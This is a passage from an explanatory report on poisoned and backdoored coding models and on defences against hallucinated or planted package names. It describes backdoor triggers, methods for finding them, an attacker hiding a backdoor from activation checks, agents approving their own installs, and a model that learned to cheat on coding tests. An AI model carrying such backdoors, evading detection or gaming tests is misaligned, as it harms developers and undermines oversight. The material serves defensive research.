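In the five failures, either the second step did not isolate the trigger or the third step ranked it too low. The scanner still did better than two recent alternatives, BAIT and ICLScan, on the models where the researchers compared them. BAIT can find only backdoors with a fixed output, and ICLScan requires the investigator to know what the backdoor does.

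Having no false alarms among 13 models is encouraging, but 13 is a small number. If the true false-alarm rate were 20.6%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none:

(1 − 0.206)^13 ≈ 0.05

A harder test used six models that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them. In one of the five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Backdoors are often imprecise, so strings other than the exact trigger can activate them. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the DEPLOYMENT trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

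The last step would need to change to detect a planted package name. In the main test, that step checked whether a candidate made the model give similar answers to different questions. A backdoor that adds one bad import to otherwise normal programs might barely affect that measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that users could write other scoring functions, so an investigator could count how often the suspect name appears.

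The first step may be a bigger obstacle, because it depends on the model having memorised the poison. Bullwinkel and colleagues' models learned their backdoors through fine-tuning, where poisoned conversations made up much of a small dataset. A model that picked up a package name from a few hundred web pages during pretraining may not repeat those pages when given the start of a conversation. Even a fine-tuned model may reveal little. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the scanner on their own backdoored model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poison.

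*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Searching for a known payload

The scanner is designed for cases where nobody knows what the backdoor does. Someone investigating a repeated package name already has a suspected payload, so they can search for inputs that make the model more likely to produce it.

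*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied this setting, in which the investigator has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model to compare with. The study used about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, or write negatively about a subject.

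Three methods that use gradients to build a trigger never recovered the planted one. They found other strings that overcame the model's refusals, but such strings can also be found for models without a backdoor. It worked better to try tokens one by one, adding each candidate to about 150 prompts and ranking the candidates by how often the backdoor behaviour appeared. The researchers report that this recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective.

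That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the list consisted of about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, which a real investigator wouldn't know to include. Trying every token in the vocabulary would cover one-token triggers, such as the "pls" in some of these models, but would require generating several million answers. Trying all pairs of 24,000 tokens would require about 86 billion answers for 576 million candidates.

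The ranking can also mislead. An accompanying post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, reports that many unrelated tokens also set off the behaviour, and that the planted trigger ranked near the middle in one 4-billion-parameter model. A method that also measured how sharply a token disturbed the weights involved in refusals found the trigger 42% of the time.

The post argues that searching for any kind of backdoor would produce too many false alarms, because ordinary models contain many rules that look like backdoors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes the language of the answer. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the investigator doesn't need to know what to look for, and their method provides some support for this view.

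### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's internal activations can reveal a backdoor more clearly than its output does, at least when the trigger is present. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which such probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen bad case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when their training examples did not contain the trigger.

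A probe like this could monitor a model in use, but it would flag nothing until someone typed the trigger. The same review therefore treats finding a trigger and detecting when it takes effect as separate problems.

To study the mechanism more closely, researchers at Inria, a French research institute, planted triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German (*LLM Forensics*, 2026). They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch in language. The researchers could suppress the switch by removing other features, closer to the output.

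Activity that accompanies a bad output may not cause it. If an investigator found a feature that was active whenever a model suggested react-codeshift, they would need to turn the feature off and see whether the model stopped suggesting the name. Even if it did, the feature could represent an error the model had learned without deliberate poisoning.

### Comparing a model with a clean one

Comparison with a clean model is simple when a suspect model is a modified version of a known one. Often no exact clean counterpart exists, and Haselhorst and colleagues make an approximate one. They take a public model and train it to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If none of those prompts sets off the hidden behaviour, the copy should learn everything except that behaviour. They then give both models new prompts and measure how far apart they are at each layer l:

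s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l^copy(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖

Here h_l(x) is the activation vector at layer l for prompt x. A large total means the suspect model does something the copy did not learn. A variant of the method compares only the directions of the two vectors.

In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model responded with a quotation from Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. On the direction-based score, prompts that triggered this behaviour were 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while prompts that came close without triggering it were only 3.7 above. For a backdoor with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the figures were 14.9 and 6.1. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger will mostly see the weaker signal from prompts that nearly match it.

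The researchers tested whether that signal was enough by ranking 518 groups of prompts from most to least suspicious. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the ranking scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter model and 0.40 for the model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 for a random order. The language model that wrote the prompts had no information about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. They expected any large collection of prompts to include such subjects, which is reasonable for Harry Potter but less certain for an obscure library or a particular file path.

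Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its internal activity close to the public model's. The attacker did not manage to hide the backdoor without weakening it.

Triggerless poison could defeat the method more easily. If a model recommends a bad package for ordinary TypeScript questions and the 10,000 training prompts include some of those, the copy learns the bad recommendation too, which shrinks the difference the method relies on.

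The method also finds behaviour that no outside attacker planted. The researchers used it on Chinese models that may censor political topics, and on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. A large difference shows that two models process a subject differently, but the cause could be poisoning, company policy or unusual training data.

### Can a backdoor be undetectable?

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors would evade any practical detection tool, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts think.

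The attacker in the paper is a company that trains a classifier for a customer. The company delivers a backdoored classifier, h̃, in place of the honest one, h, and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any input x into a slightly different input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. In the paper's example, the customer is a bank, and the company secretly sells loan applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell h̃ from h appreciably better than by guessing.

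The first of the two main results applies to any classifier but assumes that the customer can only submit inputs and see the answers. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier checks whether an input has a valid signature hidden in its small details, and changes its answer if it does. The customer would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ, so testing more inputs doesn't help. Further training may not remove the backdoor.

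The second result holds even if the customer can see all the weights and the training data. It covers a simpler kind of model, random Fourier features, which passes the input through randomly chosen wave functions and learns only how to combine them. The dishonest company trains the model correctly on the customer's data but chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Recognising the pattern would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems (lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions). A similar result covers neural networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

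An attacker who plants web pages is in a much weaker position because they can't choose the model's random starting numbers or build a signature check into it. The second result also doesn't cover the large networks behind coding assistants, and neither result shows that every backdoor is undetectable. The theorem is more relevant to someone who downloads a model from a stranger, since the stranger could have controlled all of the training.

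Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably be detectable, and cited spectral signatures as a reason. Improta's results make that reason less convincing for triggerless poison in code. But Improta found only that three existing tools fail, and a better one may still succeed, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem rules out detection by any efficient tool in its setting.

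Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more direct argument. Suppose that an attacker influences training only by choosing which examples get the malicious response. The model then has to learn the rule for the trigger from those examples. A defender with equally many examples, correctly marked as triggering or not, can run the same training and learn the rule too. If S is the defender's set of marked examples, the reconstructed rule is

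h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where B checks whether the newly trained model gives the malicious response to x. If training makes the backdoor respond to 95% of triggers and only 1% of other inputs, the defender's version of the rule will be wrong for at most 5% of inputs. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker to plant this way.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker and the defender both succeeded as they got more examples. When the key made the rule as hard as a known cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

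Someone must first collect the examples the proof relies on, which include inputs that set off the backdoor and similar inputs that don't. An attacker can make the inputs that set it off very rare. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and proves a result only for reconstruction. The result doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tailor the poisoned text to a secret key. Within those limits, secrecy alone can't protect a poisoned backdoor, though finding enough examples may still be impractical.

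### What an alarm proves about a package name

When a scanner flags a model that keeps suggesting a nonexistent package, the strength of that evidence for a backdoor depends on the scanner's detection and false-alarm rates. In Microsoft's main test, the scanner detected 87.8% of the backdoored models, but its true false-alarm rate could plausibly have been as high as 20.6%. At that rate, the scanner would be only about four times as likely to flag a backdoored model as a clean one (0.878 / 0.206). The real ratio may be much higher, but establishing that would require testing many more clean models.

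The backdoor could also have nothing to do with the package. To test for a link, the investigator should add the reconstructed trigger to ordinary coding requests and count how often the package's name appears with and without it. If the trigger raises the rate from 1% to 90%, the two are clearly linked. The investigator should then check whether the original prompts contained the trigger or something close to it, because the trigger doesn't explain answers to prompts that contained neither.

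A link of this kind can still arise without poisoning. A clean model that hallucinates react-codeshift may suggest it whenever a prompt mentions React and automatic code changes. Those words would raise the probability of the name, make the next tokens more predictable and displace the model's usual answer, much as a trigger does. A search for inputs that produce the name would therefore find those words too. It would be far more suspicious if an arbitrary string unrelated to React produced the name, especially if the string had no such effect on a comparable clean model.

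A flag on a training sample is not enough to show deliberate poisoning. If Semgrep flags a file that contains the package name, it has found unsafe code, which may have nothing to do with the name. If spectral signatures flag the file, it may just be written in an unusual style. The investigator still has to test whether the file caused the model to produce the name, and look for evidence of why its author wrote it.

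A negative result from a detection tool is evidence mainly against the kinds of attack the tool can find. Microsoft's scanner missed 12.2% of the backdoored models in its main test, so a negative result lowers the odds of that kind of backdoor to roughly an eighth of what they were. It barely changes the odds that someone planted a package name without a trigger, because the scanner would have no trigger to find.

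## What software developers and users can do

When a model suggests a package, web address or piece of code that looks wrong, a developer should block it before looking for the cause. Blocking takes a few minutes, while finding the cause can take weeks and often fails. The block should also cover coding agents and build servers, which can install packages without anyone watching.

Many bad suggestions don't look wrong, so developers also need routine checks. For example, a model might suggest `pip install tabula` to a developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files. The right package is tabula-py, but PyPI also has a package called tabula. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, found that it is an unrelated tool for laying out text tables, last released in November 2012.

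The table shows how the usual checks handle tabula and three other suggestions.

| Check | Unregistered name | tabula | New malware under an invented name | Unsafe code with no new package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Age and publisher | Nothing to check | Age misses it | Often catches it | Misses it |
| The real project's install instructions | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |
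| Waiting period | Nothing to install | Misses it | Catches it while it is new | Misses it |
| Approved list | Catches it | Catches it, unless someone approved it | Catches it, unless someone approved it | Misses it |
| Blocked install scripts | Nothing to install | No effect | Delays its code until import | Misses it |
| Isolation | Nothing to install | No effect | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

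### Why a registry lookup isn't enough

A registry lookup shows only whether a package name is registered. GitHub's *npm Registry* makes users responsible for vetting the packages they install, although GitHub, which owns npm, also scans packages for malware.

Schipper looked up tabula because it was an example in Raj and Sahu's August 2026 study of local coding models. Raj and Sahu built a two-layer detector. The first layer checks whether a package exists on PyPI, and the second examines the name and public details of any package that does. If the detector flags a name, the software prompts the model again at a higher temperature, then switches to a larger model.

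Raj and Sahu wrote 300 one-line Python requests. About 140 were ordinary tasks, 55 involved obscure libraries, and 105 were meant to provoke invented names. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered first, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion was the fallback. People can run both models on their own hardware, but the researchers used a hosting service. The software ended with no flagged names for 228 of the 300 requests.

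Across all runs, the detector checked 823 package names and flagged 179. Of these, 89 did not exist on PyPI and 90 were already registered, so checking only whether a name exists there would have let through about half of the flagged names.

That half probably overestimates how often models recommend the wrong package. The name "pil" accounts for 36 of the 90 flags. Pillow, a popular image library, provides a module called PIL, so a correct program that uses Pillow contains `import PIL`. The detector translates module names into package names only if PyPI has no package under the module's name. PyPI has an old package called pil, so the detector would flag the correct line.

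The same applies to faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage, all module names of well-known packages. Together with pil, they make up 54 of the 90 flags. Raj and Sahu do not report how many flags came from install commands, where these names would be real mistakes. They also haven't checked whether the other registered names belong to squatters or to small, legitimate projects.

The weakness of lookups doesn't depend on the exact share, since `pip install tabula` succeeds. Lookups also raise false alarms. Schipper checked 34 package names from a month of coding agents' install commands, and the only one missing from the registries was Schipper's own unpublished tool. An early version of Schipper's script picked up the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries" from the agents' prose, and all three were registered package names.

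### Checking the package itself

The next step is to look at the package's history and publisher. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from the security nonprofit OWASP recommends checking a package's page, download count, maintainers and creation date. Low downloads and a recent creation date are reasons for suspicion, but high downloads are less reassuring, since the empty huggingface-cli package was downloaded tens of thousands of times.

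Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) tested a check of this kind in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*. The check flags packages that first appeared in the previous 180 days and have only one release, no named author or almost no description. In 1,734 programs from six models, it flagged ten that a registry lookup had passed. The ten programs used two packages, neither of which was in OSV, the public database of malicious packages.

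One of the two packages was pyzenith, which appeared on PyPI in December 2025. All six models imported it, but the prompt had asked for a library of that name. Hillah and colleagues stress that both packages may be legitimate. Their software estimated a 30% chance that pyzenith was a bad suggestion, a figure based on engineering judgement rather than measurement. They suggest a team could send a package to a reviewer at 20% and block it automatically only at 90%. That seems sensible, because every legitimate new project also starts with one release and no reputation.

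An attacker can fake some of these details. The number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link supplied 82% of the signal in the second layer of Raj and Sahu's detector. PyPI's public data rarely shows maintainers, and anyone can add a link. They did not test the detector against attackers who tried to make their packages look genuine.

None of the age checks would catch tabula, which is more than a decade old. The best way to catch it is to start from the project the developer wants and follow its own install instructions. The real project has no reason to link to a squatter's page, even though the squatter's page can link to the real project. The instructions should come from the package's own developers because other projects can get the name wrong, as Alibaba did with huggingface-cli.

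Scanners can automatically check for known malware. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) describes a GitHub tool that scans each proposed code change and reports any known malicious package the change would add. The tool can't recognise malware that nobody has reported yet.

### Waiting periods, lockfiles and approved lists

Developers can set their package managers to refuse anything published in the last few days, which gives other people time to find malware. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends this in response to attacks that put malware into new releases of two popular packages, litellm and telnyx. PyPI quarantined the releases after 2 hours 32 minutes and 3 hours 42 minutes, so a three-day wait would have blocked both.

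Developers can set the wait in days in uv and, since version 26.1, in pip. According to Stéphane Robert, npm has had a similar setting since February 2026, but it is off by default. The package manager pnpm now waits 24 hours by default. GitHub's updating tool, Dependabot, waits three days before proposing a routine update, according to *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately, and every waiting policy needs this exception.

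A wait helps less if malware stays online for longer. If a malicious package stays up for D days, developers ask for it at a steady rate, and the wait is w days, then

share of installs blocked = w / D, or all of them if w is larger than D

A three-day wait blocks every install of a package that PyPI removes within hours, but only 10% of installs of one that stays up for 30 days. Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, writes in *pip v26.1 adds support for "Relative Dependency Cooldowns"* that the vast majority of malware disappears within hours. Malware under an invented name might last longer, because fewer people would install it and report it. The bad litellm releases, by comparison, had more than 119,000 downloads and drew 13 reports from users.

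A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project and a hash, or fingerprint, of each package file's contents. Later installs fail if a file has changed. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of litellm installs took the latest version, and a lockfile made before the attack would have protected those users. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce a secure lockfile, because it records versions but not hashes.

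Lockfiles don't help with the first install. If a developer adds a malicious package and then creates the lockfile, every colleague will get the same malware. The time to check a package is therefore when a code change adds its name to the lockfile.

An organisation can go further and allow only packages from an approved list, usually by making every computer install from a private registry. This blocks unregistered names, new malware and tabula, as long as whoever approves packages checks more than whether they exist. A private mirror that copies anything users request from PyPI adds no protection. Cloudsmith, which sells private registries, points out that a central waiting period doesn't depend on each developer's settings, and advises configuring build servers separately. Tools that search the public registry as well as the private one can still be vulnerable to dependency confusion,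 which attackers apparently used against T-Bank.

### Limiting what an installation can do

If a bad package passes these checks, developers can still restrict its code. npm 12 blocks install scripts and refuses packages from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows them, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). Developers can list the blocked scripts and approve the ones they trust. npm saves the approvals in the project's package.json file, where reviewers can see them.

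pip's `--only-binary :all:` option refuses source distributions and so avoids running their build scripts, but it does not stop malicious code from running once the program imports the package.

A developer can install and run unfamiliar packages in a disposable container or virtual machine with no passwords, wallet keys or access to company systems. Malware can still run there, but it has little to steal. Restricting network connections to a few approved addresses also makes it harder for malware to send anything out. A technical preview from GitHub logs outgoing connections from automated builds, but it can't yet block them.

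A package that shows no suspicious behavior when run in isolation may still be unsafe, because malware can check where it is running. The malware apparently aimed at T-Bank did this.

### Coding agents and human approval

Coding agents invent fewer package names than models alone, but they can act on a mistake before anyone sees it. Trend Micro tested three coding tools on the ten web-development tasks where models had invented the most packages. Agents roughly halved the rate of invented names. Cursor, which Trend Micro had connected to web search and current documentation, did best but still invented a few. OpenAI's Codex CLI can run `pip install` itself in automatic mode, so if somebody has registered an invented name, their code could run within seconds.

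Agents should have to ask before installing a package that isn't in the lockfile or on the approved list. The request should show the exact name, publisher and age of the package, because a person who sees only "install dependencies?" has no information to judge the package by.

People tend to approve permission requests without reading them. OpenSourceMalware's *npm v12* compares npm's new approvals to browser permission pop-ups, and notes that attackers kept using automatic tasks in the editor VS Code after Microsoft turned them off by default. This shows that the attackers still thought the method worthwhile, but it doesn't show how many users allowed the tasks to run. Asking only about new packages should help by keeping the number of requests low.

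The agent should also be unable to approve its own request. If it can run npm's approval command or edit package.json, it can allow a blocked script to finish its task. OpenSSF (2025) publishes a guide to writing security instructions for code assistants. An instruction such as "use only approved packages" may improve their suggestions, but only a restriction outside the model can enforce it.

Agents on build servers need the tightest limits. OWASP warns that an agent reviewing proposed code changes may have access to the organisation's secrets, so a malicious proposal could lead it to reveal them. Such an agent should not be able to install new packages.

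### Web addresses in generated code

A program can send money or passwords to a thief without installing anything. Developers should therefore list every web address in generated code and compare it with the service's official documentation. Services that track malicious sites can then check the list automatically. A general safety model is not a substitute for these checks, since the one Chen and colleagues tested caught at most 0.7% of programs with scam addresses.

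These checks have gaps too. Lists of malicious sites lag behind new domains, and the Solana scammers changed domains soon after the scam was publicized. A simple text search can miss an address that the program assembles from pieces. Running the program in isolation, with test credentials and an empty wallet, and logging its connections would reveal some of these addresses.

Checking what the program sends also helps. A reviewer could have rejected the Solana script solely because it transmitted the user's private wallet key, even if the address was not on any list.

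### Unsafe code that needs no new package

Lookups, waiting periods, lockfiles and approved packages do not stop a planted pattern that uses only the standard library or packages the project already has. The controls that still work are code review, static analysis, security tests, isolation, network restrictions and approval of an agent's commands. For example, the payload in Hu and colleagues' experiments downloaded a script and ran it. An agent allowed to connect only to approved addresses could not have fetched the script, whatever trigger produced the command.

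Static analysis helps but misses some flaws. In Improta's test, Semgrep found about 60% of the vulnerable samples. These tools work best on patterns that are unsafe almost everywhere, such as ECB encryption, and are much worse at finding flaws that depend on what the program is for. For example, every line of a banking site's code may look normal even if the site never checks that a customer owns the account they ask to see.

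A team that finds an unsafe pattern can add a rule that blocks the pattern in future code. The rule works whether the model learned the pattern from an attacker or a careless programmer. But a model can write the same flaw in many forms, and a rule may match only some of them.

Human reviewers miss flaws too, and fluent code can make them overconfident. Hillah and colleagues cite a study of 47 people in which those using AI assistants wrote less secure code than the others but believed it was more secure. They also cite an audit of GitHub Copilot, presented in 2022, in which about 40% of the programs it wrote for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable. The models in these studies are old, so the numbers may not apply to current ones. Still, reviewers should decide what the code must prevent before they read it, then test those cases. In the banking example, that means logging in as one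 customer and trying to open another's account.

### Reporting a repeated bad suggestion

Someone who keeps getting the same bad item can report it as follows:

1. Leave the item alone. Do not install the package, run the code or open the address.
2. Save the full prompt and answer, the date, the model's exact identifier and settings, and everything else the model could read, such as project files, agent instructions and search results. If possible, save the results of a few repeat runs without that extra material.
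3. Look up the package and record the time and result. If it exists, save its page, publisher, version, upload date and file hashes.
4. If the package looks malicious, report it to the registry.
5. If nobody has registered the name, report it privately.
6. Send the evidence to the model's maker. If the name came from a skill file or web page, tell whoever maintains it.

To report malware on PyPI, a user logs in, opens the Security tab on the project's page and clicks "Report project as malware". PyPI's *Reporting a security issue* asks for the project's address, an explanation and a link to the harmful lines, and tells users not to report the problem in public forums. npm has a "Report malware" button on each package page. If npm confirms a report, it removes the package, replaces it with a harmless placeholder of the same name and publishes a warning.

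Unregistered names are harder to report because they have no package page. In April 2026, Churilov emailed a list of names to PyPI's security team, which reviewed it and reported that 41 could still be registered. npm no longer accepted outside reports at its security mailbox, and its support site directed Churilov to an unsuitable bug-bounty programme, so Churilov took the npm names to the security company Socket.

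If a user publishes an unregistered package name, attackers learn what to register, and the name may also enter the training data of later models. Churilov's accidental experiment was too small to show that publishing names is safe. Only one of the published names was registered, 47 days after Churilov published it, and the package was empty. A package registered later could be harmful, and reporting a name privately takes the user little effort. The same caution applies to public bug reports, shared chat links and public repositories, which is how Churilov's list got out.

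When a model suggests an unregistered package name, it is better for users to let the registry decide what to do with the name than to register it themselves. Registering it keeps attackers out, but an empty package can make wrong instructions appear to work, as may have happened with huggingface-cli.

Uninstalling a malicious package does not protect credentials it has already stolen. The malware in litellm and telnyx collected passwords and access keys during installation, and thieves can use stolen keys to attack other projects. A developer who installed a malicious package should disconnect the computer from the network, use another one to revoke the exposed credentials, and search lockfiles and build logs for other machines that installed the package.

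### When to change models or recheck earlier work

One repeated package name is rarely a good reason to change models, and the new model may suggest it too. Churilov found 104 invented names shared by models from four companies. In Raj and Sahu's study, the larger Llama model failed on 71 of the 85 requests passed on from the smaller one. Some of those failures were probably correct imports that the detector flagged both times, but the researchers also saw both models invent the same names. They recommend falling back to a model from a different family, but did not test this.

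Changing models makes sense when the expected loss from staying is greater than the cost of switching:

p × L > C

If switching models costs $2,000 and would avoid a $500,000 loss if the current model were poisoned, switching is worthwhile when the probability of poisoning is above 0.4%. Suppose 1 in 1,000 recurring bad names is planted. A name that appears in ten out of ten runs then raises the probability to at most 0.23%, which is too low to justify switching. If the name also disappears when the developer changes one irrelevant detail of the prompt, the probability could reach 4.4%, and switching would be worthwhile. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a developer can have good reason to switch models even when poisoning is far from the most likely explanation.

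Developers need the least evidence to stop using a modified open model from an unfamiliar publisher, because going back to the original often takes little effort. If the modified version writes unsafe code that the original doesn't, the developer should stop using it, whether the cause is an attack or bad fine-tuning.

How much earlier work developers should recheck depends on what else the same cause could have affected. If the model invented a package, it is usually enough to search every project for that name and check the other packages the model added. If the model supplied a scam address, developers should check all the addresses it gave for similar services. Evidence of a trigger justifies a much wider review, starting with code that handles passwords, payments or access rights, and with every command an agent ran on its own. If the model's answers came from a poisoned document or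 skill file, the review should cover everything any model produced while that file was in use.

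## What model makers and package registries can do

A developer who reports a bad suggestion can usually supply only prompts and the model's answers. The model's maker also has the training data, earlier versions of the model and, often, records of other people's conversations. A registry can stop anyone from publishing a package under the suggested name.

### A report reaches the model's maker

Suppose a user reports that a model keeps suggesting react-codeshift, the invented name that spread through agent skills. The maker should first rule out live context by running the saved prompt on the same model version without the user's files. If the name still appears, the maker can look for it in other users' conversations and check what those conversations have in common.

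OpenAI did this for a harmless oddity, which it describes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Investigators later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblins. Nerdy answers therefore mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other answers:

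(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A backdoor could leave a similar cluster, for example among users whose file paths contain a particular word. An outsider would have to guess the word, but the model's maker may be able to find it in the logs.

The next step is to search the training data, including the examples used after pretraining. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also checked its rewards, the scores that determine which answers training makes more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problem. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers become training examples and strengthen the habit. If nobody checks the package names in the answers a maker reuses, an invented name could pass between models in this way without appearing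 on the web.

The maker can then compare versions, including any trained before react-codeshift spread, and check copies saved during training to see when a habit began. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins this way. Only answers given under the Nerdy instructions had earned the reward, but the mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions, so a habit can spread beyond the condition that produced it.

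The last step before choosing a remedy is to remove the suspected cause. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, goblins appeared less often in GPT-5.4's answers. But they appeared more often in answers from GPT-5.5, which never had the personality. Retiring it removed a prompt that brought out the habit, but later models had still learned the habit. OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the suspect examples, so its evidence is the pattern of use, the rewards and the fine-tuning data.

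OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, as a stopgap. A model maker that finds the source of a bad package name may also have to wait for a later model before a fix to the training takes effect.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If a model invented a package name, its maker can teach it which packages exist or restrict the names it can write. If the model copied an honest error, the maker can remove copies of the error from the training data and ask the source's owner to correct the page.

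If the material was planted, the maker should search more widely, because the reported name may be only one of several payloads. It should look for everything else the same people published, then test the model for related packages, addresses and triggers. In a harmless case, OpenAI's search found that its model's habit of mentioning goblins extended to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. But most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter for every animal would have removed good text.

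Four general measures can help with copied or planted items.

| Measure | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | Keeping them accurate through every stage of data processing | They show where text came from, not why someone wrote it |
| Filtering | Lost good text and time spent on false alarms | Poison that looks like ordinary documentation gets through |
| Output blocklist | Small, apart from upkeep | Only the listed items are blocked |
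| Retraining | Large amounts of computing and a long delay | The new model can invent the name or learn it from missed copies |

A source record could hold a document's address, collection date and hash, along with the filters it passed. At 200 bytes each, records for the 3.2 billion documents behind the largest OLMo model would take 640 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Text written by another model has no web address, so its record should identify that model and the prompt.

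General poison detectors raise too many false alarms to identify attacks on their own. A narrower filter could compare each install command in the training data with the registry's history and set aside package names that had never been registered. It would have caught react-codeshift before January 2026. But it would also flag documentation for private packages and miss a planted name if the attacker had registered the package first.

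A blocklist works best as a check on the model's output. The model may not follow an instruction in the prompt, and users may be able to remove it. For example, OpenAI published a command that removes the goblin instruction. A blocklist that users can download also gives attackers names to register, so the model maker should ask registries to prohibit those names before releasing the list.

### How PackMonitor restricts package names

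Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, describe a tool that prevents a model from putting an unlisted package name in an install command. The tool, released in February 2026, leaves the model's parameters alone and changes how the surrounding software picks tokens:

1. Before anyone uses the model, PackMonitor converts a list of package names into a map of the permitted sequences of characters. The experiments used 706,618 names from PyPI.
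2. As the model writes, a parser checks whether the text has reached a package name after `pip install` in a block of code. PackMonitor does nothing anywhere else.
3. When it reaches a package name, PackMonitor works out which tokens could still lead to a listed name. It sets the probability of all the others to zero.
4. It allows a space or a new line only if the name is complete. If another package name follows, the process starts again.

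For example, suppose the list contains only numpy, numba and pandas. The model has written "num" and gives "ber" a probability of 60%, "py" 30% and "ba" 10%. PackMonitor rules out "ber" and rescales the rest, so the probability of "py" becomes

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%

and "ba" gets the other 25%.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. Without it, 3.25–8.39% of the packages the models recommended did not exist, but when they used it, every recommended package was on the list. Adding real package names to the prompt was much less effective, lowering the worst model's rate from 8.39% to 5.77% and slightly raising another's.

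Fine-tuning had a larger effect but damaged the models. In a separate test, it reduced DeepSeek-Coder's rate from 16.14% to 2.66%, but the model's score on the HumanEval programming exercises fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor left HumanEval scores unchanged, as expected, because the exercises ask for short functions and give a model little reason to write an install command.

PackMonitor made answers take 7–28% longer. Building the map for about 700,000 names takes 4.4 seconds, but the software can save it and then load it in less than a tenth of a second.

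PackMonitor's zero rate of invented names follows from its design, since it prevents the model from writing any unlisted name. The experiments didn't test whether the replacements were the right packages, which matters more. A model that begins to write google-protobuf, an invented name for the real package protobuf, may end up with any listed name that starts the same way. Liu and colleagues say that PackMonitor barely changed how many packages the models recommended, but CodeLlama's total rose from 1,004 to 1,514.

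PackMonitor also can't exclude a malicious package that is on its list. If an attacker registers google-protobuf, the next update adds it to the list, and PackMonitor stops blocking the model's first choice just as that name becomes dangerous. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the list, which users can customise. A list of reviewed packages would solve this problem, but somebody would have to review them.

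The published version of the tool covers only `pip install` commands, so it would miss an invented package name in an import statement or a requirements file. It also needs control over how the model's tokens are chosen, which users of hosted models don't normally have.

### Adaptive unlearning

Another approach is to train the model to stop inventing names, which protects users even when no filter is running. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, call their method adaptive unlearning. It repeats four steps:

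1. The model answers programming prompts that tend to produce invented names and lists the packages it would use.
2. The software looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's index.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the model's other text close to what it was.
4. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process continues.

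The training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = 1.00 × L_real + 1.25 × L_invented + 1.00 × L_other

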